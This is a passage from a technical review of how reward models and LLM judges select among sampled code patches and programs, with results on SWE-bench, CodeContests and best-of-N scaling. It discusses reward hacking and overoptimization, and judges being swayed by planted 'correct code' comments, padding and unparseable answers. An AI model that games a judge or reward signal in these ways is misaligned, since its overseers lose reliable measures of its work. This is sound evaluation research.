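| DeepSWE, reading | 46.8% | 33.8% |
| DeepSWE, generated tests | 45.4% | 32.4% |
| SWE-RM | 38.0% | 25.4% |

For the stronger Max model, three of the four earlier scorers did slightly worse than a single attempt, despite having 32 to choose from. The researchers give no pass@32 figures for these pools, but SWE-RM found more correct patches in them, so the SWE-Gym scorer's selection error must have been at least 10.8% for Flash and 9.2% for Max.

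Part of the problem was that the SWE-Gym scorer accepts at most 32,000 tokens, and many attempts are longer. When Shum and colleagues limited their own scorer, SWE-RM, to 32,000 tokens, it could score only 12.5% of the attempts, and its top-scored attempt failed on 32.6% of the tasks. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, it could score every attempt, and the failure rate fell to 25.6%. SWE-RM also had about 100,000 training examples, compared with fewer than 3,000 for the SWE-Gym scorer.

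The pooled AUROC barely reflected this difference. For the Flash model's attempts, it was 0.776 for the SWE-Gym scorer and 0.783 for SWE-RM, yet their top choices failed on 48.8% and 38.0% of the tasks, respectively.

A scorer can also write down what a good patch should do before it looks at any candidate. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the project's code and writes a checklist for the issue, weighting each item from 1 to 3. For every patch, GPT-5 then marks each item as met or not met without running the patch, and the score is the weighted share of items met. Raghavendra and colleagues tested this and several other methods on 16 patches per task from two Qwen models.

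| Method | Qwen3-32B: fails | Selection error | Qwen3-Coder-30B: fails | Selection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 77.4% | 28.8% | 60.4% | 26.0% |
| Patch most like the others | 66.8% | 18.2% | 52.4% | 18.0% |
| Generated tests | 66.4% | 17.8% | 51.0% | 16.6% |
| LLM judge | 62.9% | 14.3% | 49.8% | 15.4% |
| Checklist | 59.4% | 10.8% | 45.8% | 11.4% |

In both pools, most of the remaining failures were on tasks with no correct patch. These made up 48.6% of all tasks for Qwen3-32B and 34.4% for Qwen3-Coder-30B. The checklist method relied on two models much stronger than the generators, so the results are good evidence that a strong model can recognise a weaker model's correct patches, but not that a model can recognise its own correct patches.

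Generated tests did little better than choosing the patch most like the others, but on short functions they often beat reward models by a wide margin. Raghavendra and colleagues suggest a test for a whole project is harder to write because it has to run in that project's environment and separate good patches from bad ones. The weak results for generated tests in the comparison by Shum and colleagues fit this explanation.

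The checklist scores also show that a scorer can have good overall statistics and still often choose a broken patch. For the Qwen3-32B patches, their AUROC was 0.886. The area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the correct share of accepted patches averaged over different thresholds, was 0.722, although only 22.6% of the patches were correct. The top-scored patch failed on 59.4% of the tasks. A scorer can improve both statistics by giving low scores to every patch for a task with no correct patch, but its top choice for that task will still be broken. Such a scorer is more useful than the failure rate suggests if the user can set a minimum score and accept no patch on some tasks.

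### Newer models and smaller selection errors

Recent generators solve most SWE-bench Verified tasks in one attempt, which leaves less room for selection error. Sunkaraneni and colleagues sampled eight patches per task from GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. LLM judges first reject patches that look wrong and then compare the rest in pairs, and the method selects the patch that wins the most comparisons. The selected patch failed on 23.6% of the tasks. No sampled patch was correct on 21.0% of the tasks, and the judges passed over a correct patch on only 2.6% (13 of 500).

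Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare patches from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. They also tested their method on five GPT-5.5 attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench V2, a set of long tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The next table compares these results with those of Zou and colleagues, who had MiniMax-M2.7 judge its own three attempts. The last column gives the selection error of a random pick from the same pool (pass@k minus pass@1).

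| Generator | Attempts | Top choice fails | No correct attempt | Selection error | Same, random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | 23.6% | 21.0% | 2.6% | 12.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 | 24.2% | 17.8% | 6.4% | 6.7% |
| Three models, one patch each | 3 | 21.8% | 15.6% | 6.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 (Terminal-Bench) | 5 | 13.5% | 7.9% | 5.6% | 9.0% |

In every row, tasks with no correct attempt account for more than half of the failures. The judges' skill varies much more than the overall failure rates suggest. They avoided nearly four fifths of the selection errors that a random pick would have made among the GPT-5.4 nano patches, but hardly any among the MiniMax-M2.7 attempts. (For GPT-5.4 nano the single-attempt rate comes from a separate run, so the 12.0% is approximate.)

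In the three-model pool, a random pick succeeds 76.1% of the time and the judge's choice 78.2%, but Claude Opus 4.5 alone scores 76.8%. The extra attempts and judging therefore solve only about seven more tasks out of 500 than that model does alone. With GPT-5.4 nano and three votes on each pair of patches, the system solved 76.2% of the tasks at $1.10 per task. A single attempt by Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking reportedly solves 76.4% at $1.05, although the two runs used different settings.

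The selection error also depends on what the judge can see. Sunkaraneni and colleagues had a judge choose from the same pool of Qwen3.6-27B patches with and without access to the project's other code. The pool contained at least one correct patch for 79.2% of the tasks. Without access, the judge's top choice failed on 33.0% of the tasks, of which 12.2 percentage points were selection error. With access, it failed on 30.4%, of which 9.6 points were selection error. The judge only weakly preferred correct patches in both cases. Counting ties as half, it preferred the correct patch in 54% of correct-incorrect pairs without access and 59% with access.

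In theory, even so weak a preference is enough if the judge can repeat each comparison many times. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that if each vote is independent and favors the correct candidate with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}+\sigma$, the chance that a majority of $r$ votes is wrong is at most

$$e^{-2r\sigma^2}$$

If each vote had a 59% chance of being right and the votes were independent, a majority of 101 votes would be right about 97% of the time. But a model tends to repeat its mistakes on the same pair, so its votes are not independent. In Kwok and colleagues' Terminal-Bench experiments, a single evaluation scored the correct attempt higher in 74.7% of pairs, and averaging 16 evaluations raised this only to 77.5%. If every pair had the same 74.7% chance and the errors were independent, a majority of 15 votes would be right about 98% of the time. The judge must therefore get many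 pairs wrong almost every time it evaluates them.

Kwok and colleagues gained more from changing how they read the judge's score. An ordinary LLM judge gives one grade, and two long attempts often get the same one. Their method averages the possible grades, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. If the model assigns 90% probability to a 5 and 10% to a 4, the score is 4.9. If the split is 60% and 40%, the score is 4.6, although an ordinary judge would give a 5 in both cases.

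In one task, an agent had to make a slow database query faster without changing its result. In the correct attempt, the agent compared the new query's output with the original's on the real database. In the incorrect one, it tested the new query only on a database it had made. An ordinary judge with a five-point scale scored the two attempts equally in 88 of 100 trials and preferred the correct one in the other 12, so with random tie-breaking it would have been right about 56 times. Averaging over the same five grades put the correct attempt ahead 69 times, and using 20 grades raised this to 77.

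## Which wrong programs receive high scores

Learned scorers read a program without running it, so they can miss mistakes that a single run would expose. Orlanski and colleagues show an incorrect program for a contest problem that asks whether a string is some shorter string written twice. The program tries each prefix of the string and answers yes if any number of copies of it make up the whole string. It correctly answers yes for "abab", but it also answers yes for "aaa", which is wrong because "aaa" is three copies of "a".

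The problem statement lists "aaa" as a sample input with the answer no, so running the program on the samples would expose the bug. A scorer that is given only the text has to trace the loop or distinguish "any number of times" from "twice" to detect it. The rest of the program looks just like a correct solution.

### Small mistakes in convincing code

To find out which failures their scorer overrated, Orlanski and colleagues looked at CodeContests programs that it ranked in the top 16 but that failed the first test. One program, ranked third in its pool, keeps a running result that it multiplies or divides by each number in a list. The first line below is its division step and the second is the correct version:

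```python
prefix.append(int(prefix[-1] / x))
prefix.append(prefix[-1] // x)
```

In Python, `/` gives a fraction and `int` drops everything after the decimal point, while `//` rounds down. If the running result is 3 and the next number is 2, both methods give 1. If the running result is −3, `int(-3 / 2)` gives −1 and `-3 // 2` gives −2. The methods can also differ for very large positive numbers, because `/` keeps only about 16 significant digits.

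Either line can be correct, depending on the problem's rounding rule. If the problem required division that rounds toward zero, as in C++, the first line would be right for −3 and the second would be wrong. To score the program correctly, the scorer has to check one operator against that rule and account for a negative input.

Another common pattern was using `/` instead of `//` in a binary search, a method that finds a value by repeatedly halving a range. The midpoint of 5 and 6 then becomes 5.5, and the program crashes if it uses 5.5 as a list position. A third pattern was removing items from a list while looping over it. A loop that deletes even numbers this way correctly turns [2, 5, 4] into [5], but it turns [2, 4, 5] into [4, 5]. After the loop deletes the 2, the 4 moves into the position the loop has already checked, so the loop skips it.

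Some of the paper's other examples don't have the bugs it describes. It warns that multiplying large integers can overflow, but Python integers have no size limit. It also lists `while len(x) > 0` as a bug pattern, although for a list this is equivalent to the recommended `while x`. The program meant to show the problem of removing items from a set while looping over it loops over a range of numbers instead, so the removals don't disturb the loop. Its real bug is that it tries to remove an item right after checking that the item is absent. The patterns therefore describe overrated programs better than they explain why those programs fail.

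Orlanski and colleagues report that three of the patterns were 46, 40 and 22 times as common in overrated programs as in correct ones. These ratios are weak evidence about the scorer, because real bugs are rare in correct programs. If a bug appeared in 4.6% of incorrect programs and 0.1% of correct ones, it would be 46 times as common in a random selection of incorrect programs as in correct ones, even if the bug had no effect on the scores. A table in the paper gives a more useful comparison, between the top 16 programs and the whole pool, which on CodeContests consists mostly of incorrect programs. The differences in that table are much smaller.

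On CodeContests, programs that failed the tests had an average rank of 65 out of 128, while those with syntax errors averaged 97. The scorer clearly recognises broken syntax, but the average of 65 is almost no evidence of how well it spots other failures, because the tests reject about nine in ten candidates and the average of all 128 ranks is 64.5. If 13 candidates passed, a perfect scorer that put them all at the top would give the rejected ones an average rank of only 71, and a scorer that put them all at the bottom would give the rejected ones an average of 58.

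The averages across all the paper's collections are more informative, because ten tests reject only about half of those candidates. The rejected programs had an average rank of 83, well below the middle of the pool, and those with syntax errors averaged 113. The scorer therefore gives most failures low ranks, but a few convincing ones near the top can make its first choice wrong.

### Filtering before ranking

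Orlanski and colleagues address this by running the candidates on a few tests, discarding those that fail, and letting the scorer rank the rest. With ten tests, this roughly tripled the scorer's accuracy on CodeContests, to 18.1%, but most of the improvement came from the tests. A majority vote among the programs that passed the same tests gave 17.1%, so the scorer added only about one percentage point, or fewer than two of the 165 problems.

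Discarding programs that Python could not parse raised the scorer's accuracy on CodeContests by about half a point. This syntax check takes much less compute than running tests, but it helped far less. Few candidates had syntax errors, and the scorer already ranked most of those candidates low.

How much the scorer helps depends on the generator and the number of tests. The table shows how often the chosen program was correct for Qwen generators of five sizes, each paired with the 1.5-billion-parameter scorer.

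| Generator size (parameters) | CodeContests, ten tests, then vote | CodeContests, ten tests, then scorer | HumanEval, one test, then vote | HumanEval, one test, then scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 1.7% | 2.2% | 64.1% | 74.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 5.7% | 5.8% | 72.2% | 77.9% |
| 3 billion | 12.2% | 13.0% | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| 7 billion | 17.1% | 18.1% | 87.6% | 86.0% |
| 14 billion | 25.8% | 28.1% | 88.7% | 86.9% |

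On HumanEval, the scorer beat the vote by ten points for the smallest generator but did worse than the vote for the two largest. A likely reason is that a strong generator often writes the same correct program several times on easy problems, which makes the vote hard to beat. A weak generator does this less reliably, so scoring the code itself helps more.

Filtering also makes scoring harder, because the incorrect programs that pass ten tests handle ordinary inputs correctly and fail only on rarer ones. Their mistakes are the hardest to see in the code. A scorer that does well on unfiltered pools may therefore add little after filtering, since much of its accuracy comes from rejecting programs that the tests have already removed.

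Zhu and colleagues use a syntax check when CodeScaler's scores serve as training rewards, because a reward model can give a high score to plausible code that doesn't parse. If $r$ is the raw score, the final reward is

$$R = \begin{cases}\ln(1+e^{r}) & \text{if the code parses}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The logarithm is always positive, so even a program with a raw score of −3 gets a reward of 0.05 and ranks above one that cannot run. Among programs that parse, the formula preserves the scorer's order.

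### Approving code that cannot run

An LLM judge can approve a lot of broken code if nobody checks the syntax first. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (November 2026) used 421 problems from HumanEval and MBPP to compare a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with two versions trained further by reinforcement learning, one rewarded for passing tests and the other for approval by a 72-billion-parameter judge. In the original evaluation, less than 1% of each model's answers were invalid Python. When the researcher generated new answers from the released files, the rate stayed at 0.4% for the model without further training but rose to 63.0% and 66.9% for the two trained versions.

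Nearly all the invalid answers had an extra or mismatched closing bracket, as in `for i in range(1, len(numbers))):`. Python rejects such a program before running it. Yet for the judge-trained model, the 72-billion-parameter judge accepted 60.6% of invalid answers, compared with 83.4% of valid ones. Of the answers it accepted from this model, 59.5% could not run. The judge had a reference solution to compare with each answer, so it may have accepted answers that resembled the reference without checking every character.

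The headline score barely reflected this damage. The study counts a problem as solved if the judge approves at least one of $k$ attempts. It also computes a unit-test score, which requires at least one of the $k$ attempts to pass the tests. The table compares new answers from the untrained and judge-trained models.

| Attempts | Judge: untrained | Judge: damaged | Tests: untrained | Tests: damaged |
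|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 68.1% | 33.7% | 11.4% |
| 32 | 96.1% | 94.0% | 42.9% | 24.7% |
| 128 | 97.2% | 96.4% | 44.2% | 28.3% |

(The test figures are too low for both models, partly because the MBPP prompts leave out the function name that the tests call.)

With one attempt, the two models are 16 points apart under the judge. With 128 attempts, the difference is 0.7 points, which is well within the margin of error. Under the tests, they are still 15.9 points apart. The judge's difference shrinks because one approval is enough, whether or not it is a mistake. If the judge approves each attempt independently with probability $a$, the chance of at least one approval is

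$$1-(1-a)^k$$

If attempts were independent, the one-attempt rates of 84.1% and 68.1% would rise to 99.6% and 96.8% with three attempts. Real attempts at the same problem are not independent, so the scores still approach 100%, but more slowly. Assuming independence, even a judge that approved only 5% of a model's answers would approve at least one of 128 attempts 99.9% of the time. A score based on "at least one approved" therefore mostly measures whether the judge ever approves anything, not whether a given approved program works.

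When the approved answer also had to parse, the damaged model's score with 128 attempts fell from 96.4% to 66.5%. Its score on the tests was only 28.3%, so many of the approved answers that parsed were probably wrong in other ways.

The study describes one incident, and nobody knows what caused the damage. The trained models came from the same release process, and it's impossible to tell from the surviving records whether the files had changed or loaded incorrectly. The results therefore don't show that reinforcement learning taught the models to fool the judge, especially since the model trained on test results was damaged almost as badly as the one trained for the judge's approval.

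A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the judge. The researcher added one extra bracket to saved answers from the undamaged model. The judge had approved 84.1% of them before the change and still approved 60.2% afterwards. When about 60% of the answers had the extra bracket, the share of problems with at least one approved answer in 32 attempts fell only from 96.2% to 96.0%. When nearly all of them had it, the share was still 91.9%, although hardly any answer could run.

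A 7-billion-parameter judge detected the brackets more reliably than the larger judge from the same family. It accepted 30.4% of the damaged model's invalid answers, half the larger judge's rate, and accepted almost as many valid answers as the larger judge did. It still approved at least one of 128 attempts on 84.8% of the problems.

### Comments, length and style

Some edits to a program change its score without changing what the program does. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) collected 200 contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution for each problem. They removed the original comments, made small edits that didn't affect the programs' behavior, and asked six LLM judges whether each program was correct.

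Adding a comment that said "correct code" raised the share of incorrect Python programs that GPT-4o accepted from 36.9% to 49.0%. For Llama-3.1-70B, the share rose more, from 16.5% to 41.9%. Llama accepted 49.0% of correct programs without the comment, so it was almost as likely to accept an incorrect program with the comment as a correct one without it. Comments can also make a model reject correct programs. When Moon and colleagues added comments describing the wrong task, the share of correct programs that GPT-4o accepted fell from 84.7% to 60.5%.

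They also padded programs with working functions that the code never called. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python. Adding eight unused functions lengthened the average program from about 350 characters to nearly 2,000.

| Unused functions | Accepts correct | Accepts incorrect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.7% | 36.5% | 43.2 points |
| 1 | 81.6% | 43.2% | 38.4 points |
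| 2 | 82.8% | 39.7% | 43.2 points |
| 4 | 85.0% | 50.3% | 34.8 points |
| 6 | 88.2% | 55.1% | 33.1 points |
| 8 | 89.3% | 53.4% | 36.0 points |

Padding made the judge more lenient with every program, especially incorrect ones. Sampled programs differ in length, so a long incorrect program's score can rise relative to a short correct one's. Asking the judge to write test cases before deciding, without running them, only partly reduced the biases and lowered its overall accuracy from 71.6% to 66.8%.

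Reward models can also give commented code higher scores. In *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, Weon and Kang (2026) added comments to programs for 353 MBPP problems and scored them with a small public reward model trained on general human preferences. The comments raised the average score by 0.083 for correct programs and by 0.154 for buggy ones. When the correct program was terse and the buggy one had comments, the model scored the correct one higher 50.7% of the time, which is about chance. When the correct program had the comments instead, it scored higher 61.5% of the time. The model is old, and scorers trained on code may be less affected by comments.

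Correcting the scores afterwards is difficult. Weon and Kang's corrections for length alone did not eliminate the 10.8-point difference between those two results. Subtracting the part of the score predictable from several surface features reduced the difference to 3.7 points. But on comments written in other styles, the same method overcorrected in one case and made the bias worse in another.

Zhu and colleagues found that CodeScaler's top-scored programs were also longer when they failed, by 28% on average. The reason is less clear here because the failing and passing programs came from different groups. Part of the difference may come from harder problems, which tend to need longer programs and are easier to get wrong. To test for a length bias, a researcher would have to compare programs for the same problem.

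*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 judges' preferences between two answers with those of developers. In chats about code, the judges tended to prefer longer explanations, while the developers preferred shorter ones. This is evidence about preferences, since the study didn't use test results to decide which answer was better.

Recent judges are often too strict. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), twelve current models reviewed matched correct and buggy programs in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy programs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (2025) also found that judges were systematically pessimistic, although they ranked programs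 reasonably well. This strictness harms a filter with a fixed threshold more than it harms a ranking.

### Order, authorship and identical behavior

A judge that compares two programs side by side may favor one because of its position. In *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), swapping the order of the correct and incorrect answers changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14%, and Claude 3.7 consistently favored the second answer. Mittal and colleagues presented each pair in both orders. When they excluded pairs on which a judge changed its choice, the measured accuracy of general-purpose models rose by 8 to 24 points. Reward models that score each program separately avoid this problem.

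It is harder to tell whether a judge favors its own code. For each source of code, *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) compares the number of programs the judge approves with the number that pass the tests. If the judge approves more programs than pass, it overrates that source. The two numbers can match even when the judge is wrong about every program, as when five of ten programs pass and the judge approves the other five. A lenient judge would also overrate everyone's code, so evidence of self-preference requires that the judge overrate its own programs more than other models' programs.

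There is little published evidence on whether judges prefer their own code. In *CodeJudgeBench*, the judges' accuracy varied depending on which of three models had written the code. This suggests that style or formatting affected their decisions, but doesn't show self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which studies self-preference in open-ended tasks, notes that other large-scale work has concentrated on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Self-preference matters most when a pool combines programs from several models. If one model wrote all the candidates, a bonus for its code would apply to all of them and leave the ranking the same.

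Comparing the scores of programs that behave identically detects surface effects more directly. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation*, found that LLM judges often gave different verdicts to programs with the same outputs on a set of tests. To correct this, they group candidates with identical results on generated tests and give every program in a group the same judge score. They then rank the groups by combining that score with the share of tests passed, weighting the tests slightly more.

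The researchers tested a method that combines a judge with generated tests, using ten candidates per problem from each of nine generators. On the 156 problems of VerilogEval-v2, a single attempt succeeded 54.0% of the time on average, and at least one of the ten candidates was correct on 71.3% of the problems. The best existing judge they tried chose a correct program 58.5% of the time, and an existing method using tests written by GPT-5 did so 59.2% of the time. The combined method reached 65.1%. Some of this gain comes from a judge and a test writer trained specifically for Verilog, but removing either one lowered accuracy by about six or seven points on average. Showing the judge the test results before it decided worked less well than keeping the two separate, because the judge then relied too heavily on tests that could miss bugs.

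## What happens as more programs are sampled

Sampling more programs raises the chance that the pool contains a correct one, so pass@k cannot fall as k grows. It also raises the chance that the pool contains a wrong program that the scorer rates highly. Best-of-k accuracy can therefore rise, level off or fall, depending on whether the highest-scoring programs are correct.

### A model with 5% correct programs

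Suppose 5% of the candidates for a problem are correct, and wrong candidates' scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose correct candidates' scores follow the same distribution but with a mean of 1.71, the separation that Zhu and colleagues reported for CodeScaler. Then 47% of candidates scoring above 2 are correct, as are 79% of those above 3 and 95% of those above 4. High scores are good evidence of correctness here because the tail of a normal distribution thins out quickly. A correct program is 17 times as likely as a wrong one to score above 2, and 73 times as likely to score above 3.

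The top score rises with the size of the pool, typically from about 1.7 with ten candidates to 2.9 with 100 and 4.7 with 10,000. The top-scored candidate therefore becomes more reliable, and with enough samples it is almost certainly correct.

Now let 1% of the wrong programs score exactly like correct ones. These mimics might contain a bug that the scorer cannot see, such as the wrong rounding rule for negative numbers. If $\varphi$ is the normal density, the chance that a candidate with score $s$ is correct is

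$$\frac{0.05\,\varphi(s-1.71)}{0.0595\,\varphi(s-1.71)+0.9405\,\varphi(s)}$$

The 0.0595 is the 5% of candidates that are correct plus the 0.95% that are mimics. As $s$ rises, the ordinary wrong programs affect the result less and less, but the ratio of mimics to correct programs stays the same. The chance that the top-scored candidate is correct therefore cannot exceed 0.05/0.0595, or about 84%, however many samples the user draws.

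The table shows the chance that the top-scored program is correct in three versions of the model. The third version has no mimics, but the scores of wrong programs have a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1.

| Candidates | Pool holds a correct one | Equal spread | With 1% mimics | Wrong scores more spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% | 25% | 16% |
| 100 | 99% | 65% | 59% | 17% |
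| 1,000 | 100% | 90% | 78% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 97% | 82% | 4% |

With ten candidates, the mimics make almost no difference, because so few candidates seldom include one. A researcher who tested the scorer only on pools of ten would not notice them. With 1,000 candidates, they cause a drop of 12 percentage points.

The ceiling also depends on how often the generator is right. If a share $p$ of the candidates is correct and a share $m$ of the wrong ones are mimics, the ceiling is

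$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,m}$$

If 1% of wrong programs are mimics, the ceiling is 99% on a problem that the generator solves half the time, 84% at a 5% success rate and 50% at a 1% success rate. The same scorer therefore has its lowest ceiling on the hardest problems, where people are most tempted to sample very large pools. Raising the ceiling from 84% to 95% at a 5% success rate would require reducing mimics from one in 100 wrong programs to about one in 360.

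### When more samples make the choice worse

In the last column of the table, accuracy peaks at about 18% somewhere below 100 candidates and then falls. With 10,000 candidates, the scorer's choice is less likely to be correct than a random pick, although correct programs still score much higher on average. Wrong programs' scores are more spread out, so the highest of them exceed the highest scores of correct programs. About 20% of candidates that score near 3 are correct, compared with 8% near 5 and 2% near 6.

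Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, derive a rough formula for the pool size at which this happens. If correct and wrong answers have average scores $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$, with $\mu_c > \mu_w$ and $\sigma_w > \sigma_c$, the highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct score at around $n^\star$ candidates, where

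$$\ln n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2$$

For the numbers in the table, the formula gives $n^\star$ of about 350 candidates. It leaves out the share of correct candidates, and with 19 wrong programs for every correct one, the fall starts sooner. Still, the formula shows that $n^\star$ depends heavily on the difference in spread. If the wrong scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1.5, $n^\star$ would be about 7 quadrillion, far too many programs to sample in practice.

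The shape of the error distribution matters as well as its spread. Gui and colleagues analyse a score that equals the true quality plus an independent random error. In the model above, a wrong program needs an error 1.71 larger than a correct program's to get the same score. With normal errors, that extra 1.71 becomes less and less likely at higher scores, so accuracy keeps rising as more programs are sampled. With Laplace errors of the same standard deviation, an extra 1.71 makes an error about 11 times rarer at any high score, so accuracy can never pass 37%. With still heavier tails, such as those of Student's t distribution, an extra 1.71 barely changes how likely a huge error is. The highest scores are then no guide to correctness, and accuracy falls back towards the 5% of a random pick.

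No test on a finite pool can rule out a fall in accuracy when more programs are sampled, as Gui and colleagues also prove. Choosing the best of $N$ candidates depends mostly on the top $1/N$ of the scores. If a scorer goes wrong only in the top 0.01%, that can change best-of-32 accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points, but best-of-10,000 accuracy by up to 63 points.

### Falls and plateaus in practice

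Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) reported one of the first experiments with learned scorers in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They trained a 6-billion-parameter model to predict whether a solution to a school mathematics problem reaches the right answer, and used it to choose among sampled solutions. Accuracy rose up to 400 solutions per problem and fell beyond that. They attributed the fall to longer searches eventually finding wrong solutions that the scorer rates highly. They settled on 100 solutions, which gave most of the benefit with a quarter as many samples.

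Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall in more detail. Human judgments were too expensive for this, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the truth. It labelled comparisons between answers to general instructions, and the researchers trained smaller scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. When a small scorer chose among $n$ answers, the gain in true quality over a random pick followed

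$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here $d$ measures how far selection moves the output from what the generator normally writes, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the scorer. The researchers chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers and then tested it successfully on 60,000.

$d$ grows very slowly, from 2.4 for 1,000 answers to 3.2 for 60,000, so quality also falls slowly after its peak. By this formula, if a scorer's gain peaks at 100 answers, 92% of that gain remains at 1,000, and it disappears only at about 5 million. Choosing a pool ten times too large would therefore waste a lot of computation but lower quality only slightly. Gao and colleagues also note that independent normal errors cannot produce any fall, so their scorers' errors must have been of another kind. However, they used another model's score as the measure of true quality, and nobody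 has shown that the same formula holds for programs and unit tests.

In other experiments, the accuracy of the selected answers levelled off instead. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per problem. On CodeContests, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of problems with one sample and 7.1% at least once with 10,000. They tested scorers only on mathematics, because they could check code by running the tests. On the MATH collection, when Llama-3-8B-Instruct drew 10,000 samples instead of 100, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the accuracy of the best selection method rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Majority voting, a reward model and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores all levelled off at around 100 samples.

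Majority voting levels off because a correct answer that appears once in 1,000 samples will never win a vote, though a scorer could still select it. The researchers also read 105 solutions to school mathematics problems that had reached the accepted answer. Over 90% of them used valid reasoning, even on problems that the model rarely solved, so a better scorer would have had valid solutions to select.

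Yano and colleagues later scored the same 10,000-sample collection, which includes CodeContests, with six newer reward models. The results for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model based on Qwen3 were:

| Candidates | 32 | 256 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All problems | 33.5% | 36.4% | 37.9% | 39.5% |
| Problems with reward hacking | 15.7% | 16.2% | 15.3% | 4.9% |

With this model, accuracy over all problems didn't level off at 100 candidates, but making the pool 256 times as large added only six percentage points. Accuracy also fell on some individual problems, which the average doesn't show. Yano and colleagues define reward hacking as accuracy that first rises and then falls, so the problems in the second row were bound to show some fall, but it was so large that the highest-scored of 8,192 answers was almost always wrong. They don't report the code problems separately, and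 some CodeContests tests are faulty.

Gui and colleagues' figures for MBPP Plus cover only code, but they stop at 32 candidates. Three reward models did worse than a random pick at every pool size. A fourth, Eurus-RM-7B, did best with two candidates and scored 5.9 percentage points lower with 32. This was the only clear rise and fall among 65 combinations of reward model and task.

They also tested limiting the pool size as a remedy. On half of the problems, they checked whether the top-scored eighth of programs was worse than average and, if so, which pool size worked best. They then applied that limit to the other half. For the six models whose top-scored eighth was worse than average on code, the limit gained 9.2 percentage points over always using 32 candidates. The gain over all 65 combinations was only 0.9 points, because most needed no limit. Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as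 good at predicting which combinations would benefit, so a researcher who already measures it would probably spot these scorers.

Performance does not always fall as more solutions are sampled, at least within the pool sizes that researchers have tried. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) sampled 1,860 solutions per mathematics problem and compared two scorers based on GPT-4, one trained on final answers and the other on human labels for every step. The step-trained scorer's lead widened as the number of solutions grew, probably partly because of how the training examples were chosen. The researchers deliberately gave the labellers wrong solutions that the current scorer rated highly, which is a direct way to reduce the number of such errors. For code, the equivalent would be to run a scorer's highest-ranked programs and train it on those that fail.

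### Limited tests as the filter

Running tests doesn't remove the ceiling if the tests miss some bugs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied sampling programs until one passes the available tests. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the filter, then checked whether the accepted program was correct with the much larger test sets of HumanEval Plus and MBPP Plus. For most models they had 200 samples per HumanEval problem and at least 50 per MBPP problem.

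In one HumanEval problem, the task is to return the positive numbers in a list. A program by CodeGen-6B also converted each number to an integer, so it would turn 2.5 into 2. It passed the original tests because they contained only integers. Other incorrect programs passed despite dropping duplicates, mishandling empty input or running too slowly on large numbers. The incorrect programs that passed also followed instructions on naming, line length and comments less often than the correct ones.

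Weaker models had a higher share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests. The relation was nearly linear across several model families, including Llama 3.1, Cohere's Command models and GPT-4o. Several weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples, because their passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts. Poor tests on some problems caused most of the effect. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems analyzed, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

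If the tests accept every correct program, the ceiling has the same formula as the one for mimics, except that $m$ is now the share of wrong programs that pass the tests. The filter cannot distinguish these programs from correct ones, just as a scorer cannot distinguish mimics, and more sampling produces both kinds in the same proportion as before. But a filter reaches its ceiling on a problem as soon as it accepts a program, while a scorer approaches its ceiling slowly as the pool grows.

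The formula also explains part of the difference between strong and weak models. Even if the tests caught the same share of every model's wrong programs, a model that is right less often would have a lower ceiling. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write more fragile programs, which could add to the difference.

### The cost of accepting a wrong program

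With a filter, extra attempts can never reduce the number of problems solved, because the user samples again only if nothing has passed yet. They can still do harm if accepting a wrong program is worse than having none. Stroebl and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct program, 0 if nothing passed, and a penalty for accepting a wrong program. When the penalty was 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison, even though the scoring did not penalize extra attempts.

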